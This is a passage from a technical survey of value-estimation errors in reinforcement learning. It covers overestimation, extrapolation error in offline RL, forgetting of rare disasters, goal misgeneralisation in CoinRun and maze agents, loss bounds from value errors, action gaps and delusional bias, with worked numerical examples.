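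In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post about these results, Seohong Park (2025) argued that current Q-learning does not extend well to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He noted that AlphaGo and the reinforcement learning of language models do not rely on one-step bootstrapping. He considered multi-step targets a partial fix, because they reduce the accumulation of bias only by a constant factor. In the earlier example with ten tied actions, ten-step targets would lower the limit of the bias from 152 to about 15, which is still ten times the bias of a single maximum.

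Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis. The blog post *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* (2026) repeats the argument that bias compounds along the chain of targets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still describes accumulated bias as a common problem that is commonly addressed with multi-step targets. It also describes an alternative, in which the agent learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated episodes of its current policy. These episodes avoid the outdated actions that distort multi-step targets, but existing methods for fixed datasets often keep them short.

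### Choosing a correction from the sign of the error

The right correction depends on whether the estimates are above or below the returns of the nearly greedy policy. If a plain DQN's estimates are too high, Double DQN is the natural first step because it needs no additional network. If the estimates are still too high, the next step is to add a second output layer trained on its own batches, and after that to give the two outputs separate later layers. If the error grows steadily with distance from the end of the episode, targets that span more steps are worth trying first, because they also reduce accumulated errors that don't come from the maximum.

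Q-values can be too high for reasons other than the maximum. One way to check is to train two Q-functions on separate data and, in each of many states, select the action with the highest value under the first. If the first Q-function's values for those actions are well above the second's on average, taking the maximum is inflating the estimates. If the two sets of values are similar and both exceed the actual returns, the Q-functions share an error that double estimation cannot remove.

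If the estimates are below the returns, a stronger correction for overestimation would lower them further. An agent that uses the minimum of two critics can use their average instead, and one with two separate networks can let them share layers. If a rough table of the environment is available, another option is to put a floor under the estimates, as Ren and colleagues did.

A policy can be poor even when the error is near zero. If an agent uses a double estimate and its returns are disappointing, restarting training with higher initial values is worth trying. In the two-state problem, initial values above 101.16 are enough to reach the optimal solution.

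Whether the bias is positive or negative, the choice to keep a correction should depend on the returns. Of Nagarajan and colleagues' variants, the one with separate networks and separate buffers overestimated the least, but it played poorly.

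## Wrong values where the training data are thin or misleading

Overestimation from the maximum shrinks as the agent collects more data on each action, because its value estimates become less noisy. If an action is missing from the data, the network still outputs a value for it, and more training on the same data doesn't correct that value because no reward was recorded for the action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting error "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

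### One untried action

Suppose a dataset from the three-state corridor contains many episodes of "near" and many of "far", "on", "on". Nobody ever chose "quit" in either corridor state. A network trained on these data happens to output 0 for "quit" in the first corridor state, which is correct, and 3 for "quit" in the second, where the true value is also 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning settles on these values:

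| State | Action | In the data | Learned value | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | near | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Start | far | yes | 2.43 | 1.62 |
| First corridor state | on | yes | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Second corridor state | on | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Second corridor state | quit | no | 3 | 0 |

The target for the first "on" uses the highest value in the second corridor state, the guess of 3, so it is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to "far". Every recorded transition matches its target exactly, so the training loss is zero and does not reveal the error, as with the missing transition in the earlier two-state proof. The greedy policy is "far", "on", "quit", which earns nothing, although the dataset contains many episodes with a return of 1.62.

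A guess that was too low would have done no harm here, because the maximum takes the highest estimate. With many untried actions, at least one guess is usually too high. If a state has one recorded action and 17 unrecorded ones, and each unrecorded action independently has a 10% chance of a higher estimate than the recorded one, there is an 83% chance that at least one does.

An agent that can act in the corridor soon corrects the mistake. It takes "quit", receives 0, and the episode ends. If the agent stores its estimates in a table and uses a step size of 0.5, the estimate for "quit" drops from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 for "on", and the agent doesn't quit again. An agent that learns only from the fixed dataset never gets that correction. This setting, called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, is attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

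Fujimoto and colleagues list two further causes of extrapolation error. In a random environment, the few recorded outcomes of an action may not reflect their true probabilities. Training also samples transitions in proportion to how often they occur in the data, so the network may be a poor fit for the transitions that matter most to the current policy.

Training on data from an optimal policy can still produce a bad policy. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent moves between two states, and the only reward is 1 for action $a_1$ in the first state. The dataset contains only the optimal moves, $a_1$ in the first state and $a_0$ in the second. An approximator that averages over similar states has one example of each action, so it gives each action a single value across both states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, these values are 5.26 for $a_1$ and 4.74 for $a_0$. The agent therefore picks $a_1$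 in both states and earns nothing in the second.

### Two agents with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network (the actor) learns to output the actions that a Q-function (the critic) rates highest. An agent that never touched the simulator learned from each of three datasets:

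- The complete experience of another DDPG agent over a million steps, with strong exploration noise.
- The growing replay buffer of another DDPG agent, with both agents training on it at the same time.
- A million transitions from a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The shared buffer gives the cleanest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and the offline agent still performed far worse in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken.

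In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted the shared-buffer comparison to isolate the cause. They trained "tandem" pairs of Double DQN networks on 57 Atari games for 200 million steps. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture but different initial weights. Both trained on identical batches in the same order, but only one, the active network, chose actions during training. After every million steps, the researchers had each network play separately.

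The passive network generally failed to learn from the same data that the active network learned from successfully. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their estimates for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, their greedy choices differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

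To separate the possible causes, Ostrovski and colleagues changed one part of the experiment at a time, mostly on four representative games:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active network's targets | Overestimation disappeared, but most of the gap in scores remained |
| The active agent acts more randomly | Much better relative to the active agent |
| It draws on a larger replay buffer | Scores mostly fell behind later instead of keeping up |
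| It makes more updates on the same data | Worse |
| It trains only the output layer and shares the others | About as good as the active agent |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | Much smaller gap |
| Half of its data come from its own play | No gap |

The first row shows that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but isn't necessary for it. In a second experiment, which gave stronger evidence of this, the researchers trained one agent normally, froze it, and let it keep playing while an exact copy trained on the new data. The copy started with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy, but its scores collapsed in all but the easiest games. They also collapsed when the copy was fitted to observed returns, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in its targets. Its error on the recorded actions became small, but its estimates for rarely taken actions drifted, and acting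 greedily on those estimates was enough to ruin its play. Likewise, an agent in the corridor with correct values for "far" and "on" would still fail if it gave "quit" a value of 3.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else constrains it. The conjecture goes further than the evidence, and limited coverage in the data may explain much of the instability. In 2020, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues obtained strong offline results on Atari when they trained on all 200 million transitions from a training run, instead of the million in a replay buffer.

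### Restricting the policy, or lowering the guesses

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from choosing actions unlike those in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model, trained to imitate the data, proposes several actions for the current state.
2. A small network adjusts each proposal by no more than a set amount, $\Phi$.
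3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

The method chooses the next action in the same way when it computes training targets. It is equivalent to imitation if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and to Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, a tabular version of this method does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that gathered the data. In the corridor, the restriction excludes "quit" from the maximum, and the values of "on" and "far" return to 1.8 and 1.62. In the robot experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task. Raising $\Phi$ on expert data worsened performance and made the value estimates less stable, which is good evidence that unfamiliar actions were the cause.

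The same remedy helped with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on Atari data from a single policy. Existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an ordinary DQN that learned by playing the games. A discrete version of BCQ outperformed the existing algorithms.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead replaces the maximum over all actions with an estimate, $V(s)$, fitted only to the values of recorded actions. The fit penalises underestimates more than overestimates. For example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, if half the recorded actions in a state are worth 2 and half are worth 0, $V$ is 1.8, close to the maximum. If only a tenth are worth 2 and the rest are worth 0, $V$ drops to 1. IQL never uses the value of an unrecorded action in a target, but it undervalues states where good actions are rare in the data.

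Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the loss that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The strength of this penalty is hard to choose. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied it on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The policy's actions stayed closest to the data at a strength of 2, but the success rate was highest at a strength of 10 and declined beyond that. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty makes all the critic's values too similar to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

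Both remedies complicate comparisons between a trained network's values and its reward. A conservative critic is meant to give low values to unfamiliar actions, so an estimate far below the true return may be the intended effect of the penalty. A restricted policy may be the best one the data can support and still be far from optimal. If the corridor data contained only "near" and the sequence "far", "quit", the restricted agent would take "near" and earn 1, even though "far", "on", "on" would still be the best policy under its reward function.

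### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

Once an offline method has learned a Q-function, it must still turn it into a policy, a step called policy extraction. Poor results may come from either part. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tried to separate them in 15,488 training runs on eight tasks. They varied the amount of data for the values and for the policy independently, and extracted policies in three ways:

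- Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those with higher estimated values.
- A constrained policy gradient (DDPG+BC) moves the policy towards higher Q-values, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.
- Candidate selection samples actions from an imitation of the data and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. With IQL values on a simulated walker, weighted regression scored 99 on average, the constrained gradient 191 and candidate selection 140. The constrained gradient roughly matched or beat weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings. This is partly because the exponential weights in weighted regression let a few transitions dominate. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$.

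Park and colleagues also compared the actions of offline-trained policies with those of experts while the agents continued to train in the environment. On many tasks, the difference hardly changed on states from the dataset but shrank on states that the agent itself visited. This suggests that the policies were already about as good as they would get where they had data, and made mistakes mainly in unfamiliar states. Datasets with more varied but less skilful behaviour often gave better results, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' findings about coverage in small problems. The main exception was a maze task with long episodes and sparse rewards, where learning the values was the harder part.

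Long tasks remained the weak point in 2025. Unfamiliar test goals don't explain why standard methods failed in the billion-transition experiments, because Park and colleagues had removed goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. Their method, SHARSA, imitates the data to propose intermediate goals, uses multi-step values to choose among them, and uses a second imitation policy to select individual actions. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but neither mastered them. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) introduced a method that learns how many steps each target should span. It outperformed methods with a fixed span across 50 tasks.

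Lin and colleagues' results from August 2026 point to policy extraction as a source of error. They trained an imitation policy and marked out the region that should contain 95% of its actions. Only 6.8% of the imitation policy's own actions fell outside this region, compared with 31.3% for an actor trained by weighted imitation and 16.8% for one trained to maximise Q-values with a penalty for leaving the data. The critics tended to rate actions outside the region more highly, which is consistent with the actors following extrapolation errors. When they replaced the trained actor with selection among candidate actions from the imitation policy, the average success rate with an IQL critic rose from 47.89% to 68.49% on 30 tasks. This method also worked well with a plain Q-learning critic, which has no protection against untried actions.

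These results don't agree on the best extraction method. Candidate selection did worse than the constrained gradient on most tasks in the 2024 study, but better than the trained actors in the 2026 study, which used different tasks and a more flexible imitation model. Both studies found that much better policies could be extracted from the same kind of critic. For long tasks, the values still seem to be the main limit. An easy way to test whether extraction is limiting a particular agent is to keep the Q-function fixed and extract the policy another way. If the return rises a lot, the old method was failing to use information that the values already contained.

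### Disasters that drop out of the data

An agent that gathers its own data can also create gaps in that data, because it stops visiting the states it has learned to avoid. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the cycle that may follow. A deep Q-network learns from its disasters and finds a policy that avoids them. New experience then contains hardly any disasters, and the old ones leave the replay buffer or become a tiny share of it. Further updates change the shared weights, and with little data to correct it, the estimated value of the dangerous action can rise until the agent tries it again.

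Dilution can leave almost no examples of disaster in the buffer. If one step in 10,000 ends in disaster, a buffer of a million transitions holds about 100 examples. If a better policy reduces the rate to one in a million, the buffer holds about one, and a batch of 32 will include it only about once every 31,000 updates. A table of Q-values wouldn't have this problem, because the entry for the dangerous action would keep its low value until the agent took that action again.

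Lipton and colleagues found that DQNs could go through thousands of disasters before learning to avoid them, and could then repeat old mistakes. This happened even in toy environments, including one with a single continuous state variable, two actions and a known solution. The frozen-policy experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues later showed a similar decline on Atari, where a good agent got worse when trained only on its own good play. An agent that is still exploring will correct the inflated value of a dangerous action, but only by having another accident.

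As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed a second network that estimates the probability of a disaster within a set number of steps. Half of each of its training batches comes from a permanent store of states that preceded disasters, so these examples never become rare. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the estimated probability from the Q-learning target. It solved the toy environments and improved results on three Atari games. The penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged if that policy never comes near a disaster and the second network correctly gives safe states a probability of zero. Otherwise the penalty changes the reward, and the agent may avoid states that an optimal policy for the original reward would enter.

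### Features that merely accompany the reward

Training data can mislead even when they cover every situation the agent meets in training. Suppose a game gives a reward of 10 for touching a coin, and the coin always lies next to a wall. A simple value function adds up a contribution from each feature, $V = w_c x_c + w_w x_w$, where the coin has strength $x_c = 1$ in the image and the larger wall has $x_w = 3$. Starting from weights of zero, gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and stops at $w_c = 1$ and $w_w = 3$. The prediction is exactly 10, but the wall contributes 9 of it, so a coin without a wall would get a value of 1. If the data also include coins away from the wall, the only weights that fit all the data are 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall.

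Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that deep networks make mistakes of this kind. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the specified reward.

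Three other experiments used mazes:

- An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.
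- An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

In the maze with keys, almost every key led to reward during training, so a high value for picking one up was correct there. The key therefore differs from the wall, which was a coincidental feature.

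A little data that separates the features can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of the level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to go for the coin by training further on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from those levels.

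Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one training level out of 1,000. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 of average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may well produce this policy. They propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. A level with the cheese away from the corner has high regret for an agent that ignores cheese, so it comes up often until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

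They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the levels. In their grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels but still failed in some cases. The approach needs a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

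It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on two different objects in turn. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. The choices were still far from random. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Explaining an agent's preferences may therefore require its training history as well as its current reward.

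### When the policy and the value function disagree

The CoinRun agent has separate outputs for its policy and its value estimates (the critic), and Langosco and colleagues examined both. They collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate high value with the end wall, as in the simple example above.

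They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. If the policy had been directing the agent to the states with the highest critic estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

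Training never forced the critic and the policy to agree. In PPO, the algorithm used in the experiments, the critic helps judge whether recent actions turned out better than expected, but it isn't used to choose actions. As long as every coin is at the wall on the right, a policy of moving right and a critic that assigns high value to the wall are both consistent with the reward. This split can't occur in a deep Q-network, because the same outputs provide both the values and the choices. With a separate actor, a correct value function would not be evidence that the policy generalises correctly, and a wrong one would not show what the agent will do.

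### Tests for gaps and misleading features

One way to test how well a network guesses the values of untried actions is to remove every transition with a chosen action from part of the dataset, retrain, and compare the new estimates for that action with rollouts that start with it. If the network often ranks the removed action above better recorded ones, it probably makes the same mistake with actions that nobody recorded. When rollouts are impossible, the returns in the removed episodes can serve as a rougher guide, since they depend on what the data-gathering policy did next. An easier check is to train two networks on the same data from different initial weights. If their greedy choices often differ, as in the tandem experiments, the data are not determining the policy. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, because both networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

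Detecting forgetting requires testing the network throughout training. Researchers can choose a fixed set of transitions that led to disaster, exclude them from the replay buffer, and log the network's values for them. A steady rise in these values is an early warning that the agent may repeat the accident.

To test for misleading features, researchers can list what always accompanies the reward in training and build test levels that separate it from the reward. In CoinRun, these would be levels with a coin but no wall nearby, and levels with a wall but no coin. Researchers can then record where the agent goes separately from what the critic predicts, over enough episodes to see a preference. Brown and Young used 100 episodes for each pair of objects. This only works for features that someone thought to list, so it also helps to vary as much of the environment as possible.

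Predicted and obtained returns should also be compared on these levels that separate the coin from the wall, because on the training levels a critic that values the wall predicts returns as well as one that values the coin. When the agent reaches the wall and the coin is somewhere behind the agent, the critic that values the wall predicts a high return, but the obtained return is 0.

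## How much return a value error can cost

A value error lowers an agent's return only if it changes what the agent does. This depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences in value between actions. An agent can therefore lose its whole return even if all its estimates are within 1% of the truth, while estimates that are wrong by thousands may leave the return unchanged.

### The worst case

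Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived a limit on the damage. Suppose that every estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ is within $e$ of $Q^*(s,a)$ and that the agent acts greedily. In some state, let $a$ be the best action and $b$ the one the agent takes. The agent takes $b$ because $\hat Q(s,b) \ge \hat Q(s,a)$. The estimate for $b$ is at most $e$ too high and the estimate for $a$ at most $e$ too low, so

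$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \;\le\; 2e.$$

One wrong choice therefore costs at most $2e$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent uses the same faulty estimates in the next state, where it can lose up to $2e$ again. Let $L$ be the largest loss from any starting state. It is at most $2e$ now plus $\gamma L$ from the next step onwards, so $L \le 2e + \gamma L$, and

$$L \;\le\; \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

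At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss can reach 20 times the value error $e$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it can reach 200 times. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a slightly lower limit, $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, for an agent that knows the rewards and transitions and estimates only the values of states. The limit is lower because the errors enter one step later and are therefore discounted by $\gamma$.

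An example with one state and two actions shows that the loss can be this large. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1, action $b$ gives 0, and both lead back to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always taking $a$ gives a discounted return of 100, so $Q^*$ is 100 for $a$ and 0.99 × 100 = 99 for $b$. If the agent estimates 99.49 for $a$ and 99.51 for $b$, each estimate is off by 0.51, about half a percent, but the agent takes $b$ at every step and gets a return of 0 instead of 100. The bound on the loss is 102 for this error, and it approaches the actual loss of 100 as the errors shrink towards 0.5.

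### When experience corrects the mistake

An agent that is still learning would soon stop choosing $b$. The target for $b$ is 0.99 × 99.51, or about 98.51. With a step size of 0.1, one update lowers the estimate for $b$ to 99.41, which is below the estimate for $a$.

This correction can fail. An agent that no longer learns will repeat the mistake indefinitely. One that learns from a fixed dataset gets no correction if the dataset has no example of $b$ in that state. In a neural network, the update that lowers the estimated value of $b$ may lower that of $a$ by just as much, leaving the ranking wrong.

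Further experience also helps less when the agent undervalues the best action. A greedy agent that underrates "far" keeps taking "near", and experience never lowers its estimate for "near" because that estimate is correct.

### Which errors count

The performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, gives the exact loss instead of a limit. Applied to an optimal policy and the agent's policy $\pi$, it states that

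$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are the expected returns of the two policies from the starting state $s_0$. Each step contributes the difference in true value between the best action and the one taken, with the usual discounting. In the loop, the agent loses 1 at every step, which adds up to 100. In the corridor, it can make the wrong first move only once per episode. If errors of just over 0.31 make it choose "near", it loses 0.62, although the general bound allows a loss of about 6.2.

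The sum covers only states that the agent's own policy visits, so errors in other states reduce return only if they change the policy. This is a problem during training, because the next policy may visit states where the agent has little data. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, prove that the true gain from a policy change differs from the predicted gain by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average value error over the states the new policy visits.

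The usual precaution is to change the policy only slightly at each update. Sandhu and Parr calculate that, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a guarantee of improvement would limit the change in action probabilities in any state to less than a quarter of a percent. Popular algorithms such as PPO take much larger steps and usually work anyway. Sandhu and Parr's alternative keeps the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy gathers data closer to where the next policy would go. It matched or outperformed existing methods on Atari and continuous-control tasks while making larger policy changes. The algorithm moves to the next policy when its value estimates stop changing, but stable estimates can still be wrong.

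Singh and Yee's bound is hard to use in practice because computing $e$ requires knowing $Q^*$. The largest Bellman error over all states and actions, $\delta$, gives the limit $e \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$, but substituting this into the bound gives $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this allows a loss of up to 200.

Second, an agent can fail completely at a task while losing little discounted return. Singh and Yee warn about this for tasks whose only purpose is to reach a goal. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 500 steps away, an agent that never reaches it loses less than 0.007 in discounted return at $\gamma = 0.99$.

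### The action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. By the same argument, if this gap is larger than $2e$, errors of up to $e$ cannot change the greedy choice. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this rule to confine the effect of network errors to states with small gaps.

At the start of the corridor, the gap is 1.62 − 1 = 0.62, so errors below 0.31 don't change the chosen action. The gaps in the two corridor states are 1.8 and 2, so errors below 0.9 and 1, respectively, don't change the choices there.

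Errors shared by all actions cause no loss, whatever their size. If every estimate in the corridor were exactly 1,000 too high, the bound would allow a loss of 20,000, but the agent would lose nothing. The loss depends on how much the errors differ between actions in the same state. If that difference is never more than $D$, the argument above gives a loss of at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for a constant error.

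This applies to the finished Q-function. During training, an error shared by all the actions in one state still enters the targets of earlier states, where it may favour the action that leads there, as happened in the earlier problem with "stay" and "leave".

A large gap makes a mistake less likely but more expensive, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out. Suppose a state has two actions, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. For a single decision, the two effects combine as follows:

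| Action gap | Chance of the wrong choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.001 |

The average loss is highest when the gap is about as large as the typical error. Decisions with tiny gaps are often wrong but lose little return each time. These losses add up when the agent faces such decisions repeatedly, as in the loop. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, unstable choices can also slow learning, since worse behaviour produces less informative data.

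Tasks with short time steps have many small gaps, because a single action changes little. If a reward of 1 is ten steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.009. If the reward is 300 steps away, the loss is about 0.0005. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studied a simulated bicycle controlled every hundredth of a second, where a successful ride often took 50,000 steps or more.

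Bellemare and colleagues changed the Bellman update to widen the gaps between action values. If an action leads back to the same state, the new target uses the value of repeating that action instead of the maximum. In the loop, $b$ must then satisfy $Q(b) = 0.99\,Q(b)$, so its value falls from 99 to 0. The value of $a$ stays at 100, so the gap grows from 1 to 100, and errors below 50 no longer change which action ranks first. On the bicycle, the modified update produced policies that balanced and reached the goal after fewer iterations. They also derived related updates for neural networks, which significantly outperformed the original DQN on Atari.

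These updates preserve the best action but, by design, lower the values of the others. The 0 for $b$ is no longer an estimate of $Q^*$, which is 99. Comparing such a network with $Q^*$ should therefore show large "errors" for the actions it doesn't choose.

A different approach makes the part of the Q-values that all actions share easier to learn. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer that computes each Q-value as one number for that action plus the sum of the numbers for all actions. To output 100 and 99 in the loop, the network needs to produce only about 33.7 and 32.7, which still differ by 1 but which it reaches sooner. On 57 Atari games, the layer improved aggregate scores, increased the action gaps and greatly reduced overestimation.

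*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that large differences in action gaps between states hurt performance. Training on squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state, but a state with a gap of 0.001 needs far more accuracy than one with a gap of 1. The paper offers this mismatch as a possible explanation and calls for more experiments to confirm it.

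### Targets that no single policy can achieve

The discussion so far has assumed that the network can rank the actions in each state independently. A limited approximator may be unable to represent some combinations of choices across states. Q-learning still computes each target as if the agent will take the best action in the next state, even when no single set of weights could produce that choice along with those assumed in other targets. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call the resulting error delusional bias.

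Their example has four states, no discounting, and an approximator with two weights, $u$ and $v$. The agent starts in state 1 and can choose "exit" or "advance" in each state:

| State | Result of "exit" | Estimate for "exit" | Result of "advance" | Estimate for "advance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 0.3, then moves to state 4 with probability 0.1 or ends | $v$ | State 2 | $0.8u$ |
| 2 | Ends | 0 | State 3 | $0.8u$ |
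| 3 | Ends | 0 | State 4 | $-u$ |
| 4 | Ends | $v$ | Pays 2 and ends | $-u$ |

Advancing every time earns 2, but no weights produce that policy, because advancing in state 2 requires a positive $u$ and advancing in state 3 requires a negative one. The best policy the approximator can express exits in state 1 and advances if it lands in state 4. This policy earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and the weights $u = -2$ and $v = 0.5$ produce it.

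Q-learning moves away from these weights. The target for "advance" in state 2 is the highest estimate in state 3, which is 2, while the current estimate is −1.6. The update therefore raises $u$. But the target of 2 depends on the agent advancing in state 3, and any $u$ high enough to make it advance in state 2 would make it exit in state 3. Raising $u$ also lowers the previously correct estimate for "advance" in state 4.

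With an exploration rate of 0.5, Q-learning settles at $u \approx -0.235$ and $v \approx 0.279$. In state 4, "exit" now has the higher estimate, so the greedy policy misses the reward of 2 and gets only 0.3. When Lu and colleagues left out the updates that combine incompatible choices, Q-learning found the policy with value 0.5, so the approximator's limits alone don't explain the loss.

Their remedy stores several possible values for each action, each paired with the weights that would make the agent take the later actions that value assumes. It discards a value once no weights would produce those actions. They prove that this method finds the best policy the approximator can express, and that it does so in polynomial time for linear approximators. For larger problems, they suggest only heuristics.

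They also show that the bias can make a Q-function trained with one discount factor outperform a Q-function trained with the discount factor used for evaluation. In one example, an agent that ignores all future reward during training gets a higher undiscounted return than one trained without discounting. A better score after lowering the discount factor is therefore not evidence that the designer's original choice was wrong.

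### Accurate values that lead to the worst policy

Approximation can also mislead an agent whose values are exactly right wherever it goes. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, demonstrate this with a choice between two paths. The true values of the states on each path are:

| Path | First state | Second state |
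|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 |

Going right yields a return 2 higher than going left. The approximator must give the first state on the left the same value as the second state on the right, and the first state on the right the same value as the second state on the left. The agent alternates between fitting the values of the states it visits and choosing the path whose first state has the higher estimated value.

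If the agent goes right, it correctly learns the values 2 and 3. The first state on the left then also appears to be worth 3, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns the values 0 and −1, which makes the first state on the right appear to be worth −1. The agent now stays on the left permanently and earns 0 instead of 2.

The agent's value error on the left path is zero, so ordinary rollouts would show no error. A rollout that forces the agent to go right would return 2 instead of the predicted −1. The failure doesn't depend on bootstrapping, since the agent fits actual returns.

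Changing the second value on the left from −1 to 1 makes the agent switch paths forever. With other rewards, the path the agent keeps depends on its initial policy.

Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on the first problem 30 times each, and all three methods consistently ended on the worse path. They also trained deep Q-networks on a version of the problem in which each state had its own input. With four hidden units, the networks learned to go right, though slowly. With two, 23 of the 30 runs settled on going left, and the other 7 kept switching between left and right.

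These networks were tiny, and large networks may rarely face such a direct conflict in the usual test environments. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent's network can occupy more than 4,000 kilobytes. They expect the problem to matter more when the environment is too complex for the network to represent fully.

### How often the greedy action changes

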